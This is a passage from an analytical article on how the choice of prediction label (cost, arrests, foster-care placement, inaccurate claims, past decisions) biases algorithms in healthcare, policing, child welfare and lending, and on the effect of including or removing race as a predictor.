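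### When cost is the goal

Obermeyer and colleagues concede that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. One purpose of care management is to save money, and patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. Cost was also the industry's usual target, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted it. Cost is also convenient because, as Obermeyer told Scientific American in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, it appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning.

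Even a hospital that cared only about money should have doubted the total-cost label. Care management works mainly by preventing emergency visits and hospital stays. It can reduce these avoidable costs, but it increases spending on things like primary care and help at home. The top group picked by the model trained on avoidable cost accounted for more of these costs than the total-cost model's top group, and it was 21.0% Black rather than 14.1%. The chronic-conditions model's top group accounted for almost as much avoidable cost as the total-cost model's. Avoidable cost can also misrepresent need, since people without a regular doctor may end up in emergency rooms more often than others who are just as sick.

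*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues instead that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a reliable measure of the care people use, and that cost fails because it is an ethically inadequate stand-in for need where access is unequal. This seems to underrate validity testing. Testing cost as a measure of need, by comparing it with blood test results in each group, will reveal the fault, as it did in the 2019 study. The ethical judgment comes earlier, when people decide that the program should serve need.

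Cost is a more reasonable target when the score is used to set payments. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and some disabled Americans, pays private plans a fixed amount for each member. It adjusts that amount with the Hierarchical Condition Category (HCC) score, which predicts next year's spending from age, sex and diagnoses. Without such an adjustment, plans would profit by attracting healthy members and avoiding sick ones. In 2024, the government used HCC scores to adjust at least some payments for 65 million people in Medicare and other programs. But past spending leaves out care that people should have received and didn't, which a fair payment might have to cover.

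Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, estimated the difference using records of 4.4 million people. They fitted a spending model to White beneficiaries only and applied it to everyone else. They estimated that Black beneficiaries would have cost $518 more per year if they had received care like that of White beneficiaries of similar age and sex, in the same county and with the same number of diagnoses. A model much like Medicare's already predicted $691 more for Black beneficiaries than they cost. Adding another $518 would only slightly reduce the share of variation in spending that payments explain, from 12.7% to 12.6% at most. Reitsma and colleagues leave the right amount to policymakers, and their estimate assumes that recorded diagnoses are accurate.

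A more accurate model could remove the existing cushion. Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, built a model called Franklin from the same kinds of data as the HCC score. On a logarithmic scale, which limits the influence of a few enormous bills, it explained 44% of the variation in cost, compared with 15% for HCC. It also moved many more Black and Hispanic beneficiaries into the tenth of people with the lowest predicted costs:

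| Share of each group in the lowest-cost tenth | HCC prediction | Franklin prediction | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 10.1% | 15.8% | 16.0% |
| Hispanic | 12.2% | 22.9% | 23.1% |
| White | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Franklin's predictions are close to actual spending. The HCC score had partly hidden the gap because it has so little information about people with few serious diagnoses, and the more accurate model revealed it. Some of that low spending may reflect good health, but Shenfeld and colleagues note that minority patients are known to cost less at similar clinical risk. They say Medicare would have to address fairness before adopting such a model. The study compared predictions and did not measure how new payments would change care.

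### Whether diagnoses are any fairer

Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need, because people who see doctors less often may have more undiagnosed illness. Guerdan and colleagues, whose error rates for the cost label came from the same program, acknowledge that this measure is imperfect.

If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap at equal scores was wider than 4.8 to 3.8, which strengthens the 2019 finding. Blood pressure readings and blood tests also show that Black patients were sicker at equal scores. These measures don't depend on a diagnosis, though they exist only for patients who came in and had them taken. Underdiagnosis is a bigger problem for the remedy, because a model trained on recorded conditions will still give low scores to people whose illnesses were never recorded. The new label therefore probably reduces the bias without removing it.

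*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 2019 study's data with a metric that estimates how many records a model needs to learn the patterns in a group. Among patients labeled high-risk by total cost, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by about 40%. When the label was chronic conditions, there was no significant difference. This agrees with the original study, but it uses the same data. Nor can a statistical comparison like this establish that a label measures illness equally well in both groups, because a label can make two groups look alike while missing illness in one of them.

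The same weakness affects the main counterexample. Rode and Leida's *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (2020) examined two cost-trained Medicare models sold by their employer, the actuarial firm Milliman. They compared 135,247 Black beneficiaries with the same number of White beneficiaries of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores from one model, Black beneficiaries averaged 21.5 chronic conditions and White beneficiaries 21.7. In the top 3% from the other model, the averages were equal. These counts used a much broader definition of chronic conditions than the 2019 study did.

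Rode and Leida think their models did better partly because they don't use past costs as predictors. That is plausible, and it means a cost label doesn't guarantee a gap as large as the one found in 2019. But their test compared scores built mainly from recorded diagnoses with a count of recorded diagnoses. An illness that no doctor had recorded would raise neither, so the test could show no gap even if one group was sicker. They acknowledge that their analysis misses undiagnosed conditions, and they had no laboratory results to check against.

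Deaths are a better check, because Medicare records them whether or not a person had a regular doctor. Parikh, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Unfairness toward rural beneficiaries in Medicare's hierarchical conditions categories score*, used them to study 4.2 million people, including about 875,000 in rural areas. The HCC score predicted more spending than rural beneficiaries actually had. The gap was largest among those poor enough to also qualify for Medicaid, whose predicted spending averaged $12,810 and actual spending $11,599. Rural beneficiaries died 17% more often than predicted by a second model, trained on the same information to predict death, while urban beneficiaries died 4% less often than predicted.

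So rural patients got less care and were at higher risk of death than would be expected from their records. Nearly 90% of them were White, which shows that the problem can arise wherever access to care is poor. Parikh and colleagues name two likely causes, low spending for a given level of illness and missing diagnoses, but their figures don't separate the two. Death is also a narrow measure of need, since arthritis and depression can require a lot of care without causing death.

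### Need and benefit

Someone can be very ill and still gain nothing from a care manager. Obermeyer and colleagues recognized this, writing that finding the patients who would benefit most is a question about cause and effect, which health systems turn into a prediction problem by assuming that the neediest patients benefit most.

Evidence for that assumption is mixed. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* that some randomized trials of care management found large reductions in emergency visits and hospital stays, while others, including a trial of the Camden Coalition's program in New Jersey, found none. The 2019 study measured who was selected, so it doesn't show how much harm the biased score did. A patient who is passed over loses little if the program doesn't work.

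Sheth and colleagues tested ranking patients by predicted benefit instead of risk. They followed 9,266 Medicaid patients in Washington State, all from the 30% with the highest predicted risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. Some clinics kept ranking these patients by risk, and others switched to a model that estimated how much care management would reduce each patient's visits. The two methods agreed on only 20.4% of the patients in the top third. Doctors who reviewed the lists found that the benefit model ranked people with newer diagnoses, denied prescriptions or a recent loss of food security higher, while the risk model did so for people with many long-standing conditions.

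Clinics that switched had 92 fewer visits per 1,000 patient-months than the 188 expected, a reduction of about half. That is surprisingly large, given that care teams engaged only 31% of the patients. Among engaged patients the reduction was 208 visits, which would account for only about 64 of the 92 if the others were unaffected. Some other difference between the clinics may explain the rest, since they were not assigned at random. All but one of the authors work for Waymark, the company that ran the program and may profit from the algorithm.

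The estimated reductions were 65 visits for Black patients, 82 for Hispanic patients and 106 for White patients. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the true effects could be equal, but Black patients could also have benefited less.

Ranking patients by benefit also depends on the choice of label. The model measured benefit only as a reduction in emergency visits or hospital stays, so helping a patient who had been going without care to start getting some did not count. Both rankings covered only the 30% of patients with the highest risk scores, so they left out anyone whom the risk model had wrongly scored below that cutoff.

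## Arrests, investigations and past decisions as labels

A medical bill records care that a patient received, while an arrest records an action by the police and a foster-care placement records decisions by a welfare agency and a court. A model trained on arrests or placements predicts what these institutions will do, which depends only partly on how the people in the records behave.

Suppose that 20% of the people in each of two groups will commit one offense over the next two years. In group A, 30% of offenses lead to an arrest, and in group B, 20% do. The arrest rates are 6% and 4%, so a well-calibrated model of arrest risk gives people in A scores that are 50% higher on average than those in B, although the groups offend at the same rate. A score of 6% corresponds to a 20% chance of offending in A and a 30% chance in B. A judge who detains everyone with a score of at least 6% would therefore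 detain a defendant in A with a 20% chance of offending and release one in B with a 25% chance, whose score is 5%.

The group that gets higher scores depends on which offenses police detect and where. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle, where concentrated policing led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did.

### Arrests for violent crime

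Researchers often test court risk tools against arrests for violent crime because they think police detect violence more evenly than drug offenses. Some evidence supports this view. The racial makeup of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that of people arrested for violence, and officers have less discretion over arrests for violence.

In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues examined this view using FBI data on about 3.5 million violent incidents known to police in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. The data describe offenders whether or not police arrested them, so the researchers could calculate how often an offense led to an arrest.

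| Offense | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

These gaps run in the opposite direction from the one in Seattle. Much of the difference comes from where the offenses happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, the arrest rates for Black and White offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5% of those with White offenders, so the statewide gap was 20 percentage points. Averaged over the 16 states, the gap was 6 points for simple assault and about 2 for murder and rape.

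A tool trained on re-arrests across Tennessee would probably underestimate the risk of reoffending for people in Memphis. Adding the city as a predictor could make the underestimate worse, because the model would learn that people in Memphis are rarely arrested. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a rule for when to leave such information out.

Fogliato and colleagues also used regression to compare incidents with similar victims, weapons and police forces. Police were still more likely to arrest White offenders for robbery and very slightly more likely to do so for assault, with no significant difference for murder or rape. But no single number from these models can be read as the effect of race, because the models fitted poorly and the link between being White and being arrested varied with the victim's race. The link was usually positive when the victim was White, but weaker or reversed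 when the victim was Black.

The paper offers two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the data also leave out crimes that nobody reported. In 2019, victims reported about two in five violent victimizations to the police.

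The defense of violent arrests as a label is partly right, because the racial gaps for murder and rape are small, especially compared with those that other researchers have found for drugs. But assaults make up 94% of the incidents in this dataset, so a label of "any violent arrest" would mostly reflect offenses with larger gaps. Combining offenses also creates a bias unrelated to race. Because few rapes lead to an arrest, a tool that predicts violent re-arrest can give a lower score to someone likely to commit rape than to someone equally likely to commit assault. Prior arrests, which are usually among the predictors, have the same faults as the label.

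### When predictions produce the next labels

Arrest data cause a further problem when predictions determine where the police look. Suppose residents report 10 offenses a month in each of two neighborhoods, and software sends an extra patrol to whichever neighborhood has more crime on file. The patrol finds another 5 offenses a month. If the files start with 11 offenses in one neighborhood and 10 in the other, a year later they will contain 191 and 130, even though both neighborhoods had the same amount of crime. If residents never report this type of crime, the files will contain 71 and 10, because the patrol will never have visited the second neighborhood.

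In *To predict and serve?* (2016), reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Lum and Isaac compared drug arrests with estimated drug use in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two mostly non-White, low-income areas than elsewhere.

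They then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a vendor of patrol software, on the police's drug-crime records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crime observed in each targeted place and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The algorithm predicted an ever larger share of crime in the places it was already targeting.

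The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if extra patrols found extra crime, but doesn't show that they do. It also leaves out any crime that patrols prevent. The comparison with drug use assumes that drug crime happens in proportion to the number of users who live in a place. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the human-rights data group HRDAG, Lum defends this assumption by pointing out that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that most drug use happens indoors. The feedback result doesn't depend on where drug crime happens. It is also hypothetical, since HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* describes what would have happened had police used the algorithm in Oakland.

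PredPol replied that it does not predict drug crimes because they "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods," according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. PredPol thus accepts the argument about labels but denies that it applies to its product. Lum answers that residents' crime reports are also biased, since people in some neighborhoods are more willing to call the police.

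A field experiment somewhat supports the company's position. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analyzed arrests from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Officers received daily maps with 20 small target areas, chosen at random to come from either a police analyst or the same kind of algorithm that Lum and Isaac tested, here using reported burglaries and car thefts. The racial and ethnic makeup of the people arrested did not differ significantly between days with the analyst's maps and days with the algorithm's. On the algorithm's days, police made about twice as many arrests inside the target areas, but more crime happened there, and arrests per crime were no higher.

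This is good evidence that the algorithm didn't make arrests more racially skewed than the analysts' maps did. It can't show whether arrests under both methods were biased, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The trial was poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop that builds up over years, because it lasted less than eight months in each division and switched between methods from day to day. Brantingham and colleagues say that "pessimism may be warranted" for systems that use arrests or discretionary crimes as data.

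Journalists later obtained some of PredPol's real predictions. The Markup (2021) found that the software was more likely to predict crime in areas with fewer White residents, though either biased records or real differences in crime could produce this pattern. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica that year. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that less than 1% of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, were right.

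SoundThinking, a police-technology company, took over parts of Geolitica in 2023. In July 2026, its *PlateRanger and CrimeTracer Integration* page still promoted its own patrol software, ResourceRouter, with testimonials from police departments. A press release distributed by Publicnow (2024) contrasts ResourceRouter with systems that can flag minority neighborhoods because they rely on arrest data. The press release uses the criticism of arrest labels as a selling point, but it is not evidence that ResourceRouter avoids the problem.

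### Foster care as a stand-in for harm

Child-welfare agencies want to know which children are in danger, but their files mostly record what the agencies did. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of suspected neglect have used a risk score since August 2016 to help decide which reports to investigate. The model behind the score predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, according to NCJA, a criminal-justice association. Screeners don't use the score for reports that allege abuse or severe neglect, which the agency must investigate anyway, according to the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*.

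Allegheny County's descriptions of the score blur the difference between the label and the construct. Its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years." An older county page describes it more accurately, as a prediction of "future involvement in child welfare." The two outcomes differ because a child can suffer harm without the agency finding out, and an agency can remove a child who would have been safe at home.

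Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, calculated what would have happened from 2016 to 2018 if the county had investigated every child with a high score. In reports where screeners had discretion, it would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of White children. The screeners, who could see the scores, investigated 50.2% and 43.1%. They reduced the gap from 17.9 percentage points to 7.1, whereas the doctors in the 2019 study had barely changed the racial makeup of their program.

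These figures replaced an earlier set after the county supplied new data. The main result held, but the tool, which had seemed better than the screeners at predicting foster care, now seemed slightly worse. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. A gap in scores also does not prove label bias, because the children in these reports may have faced different levels of danger.

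The county argues that its tool reduces disparities compared with screeners' earlier decisions. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that the Black–White gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk referrals fell from 10.6% to 1.8%. Among investigated referrals, the gap in removal rates fell from 4.3% to 1.2%. Across all discretionary reports in Stapleton and colleagues' data, the gap in investigation rates barely changed, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 after it. Both findings can be true because the county's first figure compares children with similar scores. That figure is reassuring only if similar scores mean similar danger for Black and White children, which is disputed.

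Another objection is that the tool could rate households with disabled residents as higher risk, according to an audit described by the ACLU of Florida. The audit also found that other designs might have been less discriminatory with little loss of accuracy. The auditors say that the county and the designers never responded to their request for feedback. Fortune (2023) reported that the US Justice Department was scrutinizing the tool after civil rights complaints. On October 31, 2026, the county's page still described the tool as in use.

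The best test of the foster-care label comes from a similar tool in Colorado. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, linked the tool's scores to hospital records, which the developers had not used. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of kinds associated with maltreatment, and this held across racial and ethnic groups, so the label carries information about harm. The result doesn't show that a given score corresponds to the same amount of harm in every group, and families also differ in how readily they go to a hospital.

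Grimon and Mills also ran a randomized trial with 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of social workers could see the scores for some households but not others. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower among children whose scores the teams could see, although the overall rate of investigation was the same. When teams could see the scores, they investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often, with no detectable increase in harm, but fewer than 4% of the children in the trial were Black.

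The workers did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that a score summarizing the family's history let them concentrate on what had changed and on the new allegation, which the model didn't use. So a tool with an imperfect label can still help people make better decisions, but the trial does not support letting the score decide. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found similar independence in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and rarely changed a decision to match a score.

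Developers don't always choose the label that best represents harm. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe their organization's audit of a national system that scores 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country. The developers tested five possible labels and chose entry into a protection program that separates children from their families, because the model could predict it best. Many children whose rights are severely violated never enter such a program, sometimes because it has no room or the agency never hears of them.

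The model scored 0.94 at ranking children by their risk of separation, where guessing would score 0.5. But only about 3 in 1,000 children were separated. The system's suggested cutoff for alerts is the top 5% of scores, which included 73% of the children who were later separated. Of every 100,000 children, the system would flag 5,000, of whom about 220 would be separated, a false discovery rate of about 96%. These figures count only separations, so a low score for a child whom the agency overlooked counts as a correct prediction.

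The model also predicted higher risk for Indigenous children, although its developers had left out Indigenous status. Foreign children were less likely than citizens to get a high score, perhaps because many had no national identification number and so appeared in fewer records. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard assume the system is still running.

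### Inaccurate claims as a stand-in for fraud

Fraud requires intent, which a benefits file doesn't record. Coston describes a model that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used to find fraudulent claims. Its label covered any claim that contained an inaccuracy, including an honest mistake. Later investigations found that the model made systematically more errors for some age and disability groups.

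An invented example shows how the label could contribute to such a pattern. Suppose 2% of claims in each of two groups are fraudulent. Another 4% in group A and 8% in group B contain honest mistakes, perhaps because people in B have more complicated circumstances to report. The inaccuracy rates are then 6% and 10%, so a model that predicts inaccuracy will send investigators to group B more often, even though fraud is equally common in both. Fraud accounts for a third of the inaccurate claims in A but only a fifth of those in B. Inaccuracy would be a reasonable target if the department only wanted to correct payments, but as a measure of dishonesty it is biased against people who have more opportunities to make a mistake.

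When the disparities became public in December 2024, the department was still using machine learning to select claims for review. It responded that a member of staff always makes the final decision. That safeguard affects whether someone loses a payment, but it does less to protect a person whose honest claim the model has already selected for investigation.

### Past choices as labels

Some developers train models directly on human judgments. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program to help select applicants for interview. According to Coston, the program was built from earlier admissions decisions and learned to screen out women and racial minorities. If the school had tested it against the selectors' own choices, screening out these applicants would have counted as accurate. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found in 1988 that the school had discriminated,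 and the school abandoned the program.

Amazon's experimental recruiting tool penalized applicants from women's colleges, as Coston notes. The company had dropped the project by the time Reuters reported on it in 2018, and said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. In both cases the developers wanted to know who would do well, but their data showed whom people had preferred. Grades or later job performance would be a closer measure of who does well, though an institution can observe them only for the people it accepted.

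A biased model doesn't prove that the people it learned from were biased. When Isley and colleagues gave their admissions model information it had lacked, including data on past student performance, its bias toward women almost disappeared. They conclude that the reviewers' decisions were probably not biased by gender.

When past judgments do favor one group, Isley and colleagues propose changing the model's inputs. Experts write hundreds of specific criteria on subjects such as coursework, grades and work experience, and a language model scores each application on them. The final model uses those scores instead of the embeddings that had revealed applicants' gender. In tests with bias added to the labels, this reduced the gap between men and women and improved measures of the quality of the selected class. The method does not correct the labels, so if past reviewers overvalued a kind of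 job that men more often held, and the criteria include that job, the model can still learn to reward it.

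## What changes when race is a predictor

The hospital cost model left out race and still gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients. Developers deliberately include race in some dropout models and clinical equations. Including race can make a model better or worse at predicting what the institution wants to know, depending mainly on the label.

### How race enters a model

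Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The model adds up contributions from the predictors to get the natural logarithm of the odds:

ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + c × group

Here "group" is 1 for members of one racial group and 0 for everyone else, and the coefficient c is estimated from the data. If c is ln 2, or about 0.69, membership doubles the odds. A person outside the group with a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. An otherwise identical person in the group has odds of 2 to 9, or a risk of 18.2%. The same coefficient raises a 1% risk to 2% and a 50% risk to 66.7%. The change is largest for people near the middle of the scale, so if the cutoff is also there, a modest coefficient can move many people across it.

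The coefficient on race is the difference in the label that remains between the groups after the model adjusts for the other predictors, not the effect of race on any person. It will change if the developer adds income or neighborhood.

In models built from decision trees, race can change the effect of other predictors. A tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions, and race can be one of them. The later questions can then differ between the two branches, so a missed appointment might add five points to the predicted risk of a patient in one group and one point in the other. Logistic regression can produce a similar difference only if the developer adds a term that multiplies race by another predictor. An ensemble such as a random forest combines hundreds of trees, so no single number describes what race contributes to its predictions.

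### A correct label and a biased one

Suppose two groups of defendants, A and B, are the same size and have files that are identical except for race. Police re-arrest 8% of group A and 12% of group B. A race-blind model gives every defendant a 10% risk of re-arrest. A race-aware logistic regression gives membership of B a coefficient of about 0.45, which produces scores of 8% for A and 12% for B.

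This example assumes that nobody commits more than one offense. If police catch 20% of offenders in both groups, then 40% of the defendants in A and 60% of those in B reoffend. The race-blind model hid a real difference, and adding race corrects the error. But if police catch 20% of offenders in A and 30% in B, then 40% of each group reoffend. The race-blind model's equal scores were correct, and adding race creates a false gap between them. The court's files and the coefficient for race are the same in both cases. A large coefficient is therefore evidence that the label differs between groups, but explaining the difference requires other evidence.

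The cost example works like the second case. When the predictors revealed need but not group, equally sick patients got the same score. Adding group would bring back the full 25% gap in need.

Loan repayment is closer to the first case, because a lender records missed payments the same way for everyone. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans that a US online platform funded in 2019. If the platform had priced risk correctly, loans to different groups should have been about equally profitable. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, so its pricing policy should have produced higher returns on loans to Black borrowers and to men, who were among the riskier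 groups.

The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a race- and gender-blind model on the same predictors. This model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers also defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men, which suggests that the platform's model made the same errors. Adding race and gender to the researchers' model made predicted default rates match actual rates for every group.

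Overall accuracy barely changed. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who doesn't. It was 0.665 for the blind model and 0.667 for the aware one. Yet the aware model would have lowered Black applicants' approval rate by 3 percentage points, raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points, and raised women's approval rate by 1.5 points. US fair-lending law forbids lenders from using such a model, and Coots and colleagues present these results only as an illustration.

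The audit has two weaknesses. Repayment is known only for applicants who got a loan. Also, because lenders are not allowed to ask about race, the platform had estimated it from borrowers' surnames and where they lived, so part of what "race" added to the model may have been information about where they lived.

### When a predictor should go

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a condition under which a model predicts the true outcome better without a given predictor. Call the true outcome Y, the label Y′, the predictors already in the model X, and the extra predictor Z. The larger model predicts the average label given X and Z, and the smaller one predicts it given X alone. Their mean squared errors, measured against the true outcome, differ by

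error of the larger model − error of the smaller model = V − 2C

V is the average variance of the larger model's predictions among people with the same X. C is the average covariance between those predictions and the true outcome among the same people, which is positive if the two tend to rise and fall together. Because V is never negative, if C is zero or negative, the larger model cannot do better, and it does worse whenever Z changes its predictions. When the predictions are linear in Z, Z should be left out if its correlations with the label and the true outcome have opposite signs among people with the same X.

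Opposite directions are enough to rule a predictor out, but the formula can also rule out a predictor that points the right way. For membership of a group, if the gaps between groups are the same at every X, it becomes

V − 2C = q(1 − q) × a × (a − 2b)

Here *q* is the share of people who belong to group B, *a* is the difference in the label between B and A among otherwise identical people, and *b* is the same difference in the true outcome. Adding race reduces the error only if *b* has the same sign as *a* and is more than half its size. In the arrest example, *a* is 4 percentage points, so adding race helps only if the reoffending rate is more than 2 points higher in B than in A. It helps if the rate is 40% in A and 60% in B, and does harm if the rate is 40% in both. A developer can calculate *a* from old files, but needs outside evidence or an assumption to estimate *b*.

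Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' main example is neighborhood. If two people have the same number of past arrests and one lives where police make more arrests per offense, police are more likely to arrest that person again. But it takes fewer offenses to build up the same record there, so that person has probably offended less and will probably offend less in future.

Some invented numbers illustrate the reversal. People in two neighborhoods commit an average of two offenses a year, and individual rates vary equally in both. Police make an arrest for half the offenses in one neighborhood and a quarter in the other. For a person with two arrests last year, the best forecast for next year is 1.3 arrests and 2.7 offenses in the heavily policed neighborhood, and 0.8 arrests and 3.2 offenses in the other. (These figures assume that offenses occur at random and individual rates follow a gamma distribution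 with shape 2.) A model trained on arrests that uses neighborhood as a predictor will rank the two people in the wrong order. Without neighborhood, it will give them the same score, which is closer to the truth.

All this assumes that neighborhood has little influence on offending itself. To see how much the assumption matters, the researchers trained two models to predict re-arrest, using 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knows who reoffended, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The smaller model was better if people arrested in those districts were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and record, and the larger model was better if they were sufficiently more likely to. It isn't possible to tell from the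 arrest data which assumption is right.

### Dropping predictors from the cost model

The 2019 hospital study's data included patients' later illnesses, so Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could test the idea against a measure of need. They used a synthetic version of the data, which the original researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future cost. The larger model used 150 predictors covering demographics, current health and past costs, and the smaller one used 128, all about current health.

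At every program size, the smaller model enrolled more patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year. It also enrolled more Black patients. A developer with only a cost label could therefore have run a better and fairer program by using less information.

This is weaker evidence about race than it may appear, because the 22 missing predictors included past costs, age and sex as well as race. The commercial model had also never used race. Past costs may well account for most of the improvement, since they reflect the same gap in access as the label.

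Changing the label addresses the problem more directly. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) also used the hospital data to compare two regression models that differed only in their label, one predicting cost and the other the number of chronic conditions. Their racial gaps differed by 0.47 conditions, and the health-label model's gap was only 0.13. That model had an advantage because it was tested on the same outcome it was trained to predict.

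### Why deleting race often changes little

Deleting race keeps a label's racial bias out of a model only to the extent that the remaining predictors don't reveal race, as Isley and colleagues showed for gender with their formula. Ceccon and colleagues' relabeling experiments show this pattern across datasets. The table compares the original labels with the extreme case, in which the researchers relabeled all of the disadvantaged group's positives as negative. The gap is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's, in percentage points. Proxy strength is the AUROC of a model that predicts the protected attribute from the other predictors.

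| Data and protected attribute | Proxy strength | Gap, original labels | Gap, all positives relabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 1 | 48 |
| Income, marital status | 0.989 | 36 | 63 |
| Local crime rates, ethnicity | 0.985 | 33 | 67 |
| Income, gender | 0.935 | 8 | 55 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.895 | 9 | 28 |
| Credit, age | 0.794 | 7 | 25 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.694 | 17 | 15 |
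| Employment, race | 0.682 | 5 | 9 |

The gap widened most where the proxies were strongest, but these datasets differ in many other ways, so the table alone can't show that proxy strength is the cause. A second experiment is better evidence because the researchers varied proxy strength within a dataset. They repeatedly removed the predictor most correlated with the protected attribute and retrained the model. As proxy strength fell, biased labels had less effect on the gap. The change was clearer in the income data, where the proxies were initially strong, than in the employment data.

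A developer who removes predictors to keep out label bias may therefore have to remove much more than race. Each removal also discards whatever that predictor contributed to an accurate forecast. The formula for dropping a predictor applies to each one, and the developer must make a separate assumption about the true outcome each time.

### The opioid-treatment study

In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing only race from a model's predictors. They used 366,825 US outpatient treatment episodes from 2015 to 2019, in which adults received medication such as methadone for opioid addiction. One set of models predicted premature discontinuation, meaning the patient dropped out, lost contact or stopped attending. Clinics could use these predictions to decide who gets reminders,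 counseling or help with transport.

| Model of premature discontinuation | AUROC with race | AUROC without | Black false positive rate with race | Without | White false positive rate with race | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.656 | 0.655 | 65% | 56% | 35% | 39% |
| Random forest | 0.686 | 0.685 | 54% | 45% | 28% | 31% |
| Boosted trees | 0.689 | 0.688 | 57% | 47% | 30% | 32% |
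| Neural network | 0.665 | 0.663 | 57% | 44% | 29% | 31% |

Including race as a predictor hardly changed the AUROC. But in the logistic regression, removing race reduced the false positive rate for Black patients by 9 percentage points and raised it for White patients by 3. The AUROC averages over every possible cutoff and over a population that was 84% White, so it can stay almost constant while many Black patients move across the one cutoff that a clinic uses. All four models were also weak, and weak models tend to give most people middling scores, where a shift in log-odds changes the predicted probability most.

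Removing race left more than half of the racial gap in place in three of the four models. In the logistic regression, the gap fell from 30 points to 17. Other predictors can carry some of the same information as race. For instance, among the patients whom the boosted trees wrongly flagged, 30% of Black patients and 6% of White patients were over 55, while 28% of Black patients and 59% of White patients injected drugs.

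Wang and colleagues suspect that the models used race as a shortcut, because they stayed accurate without it. But different base rates could also explain the unequal false positive rates. By their counts, 60% of Black patients' episodes and 53% of White patients' ended in premature discontinuation, and even a calibrated model usually has unequal false positive rates when base rates differ. They did not report calibration by race, which would help show whether including race made the scores more or less accurate for Black patients.

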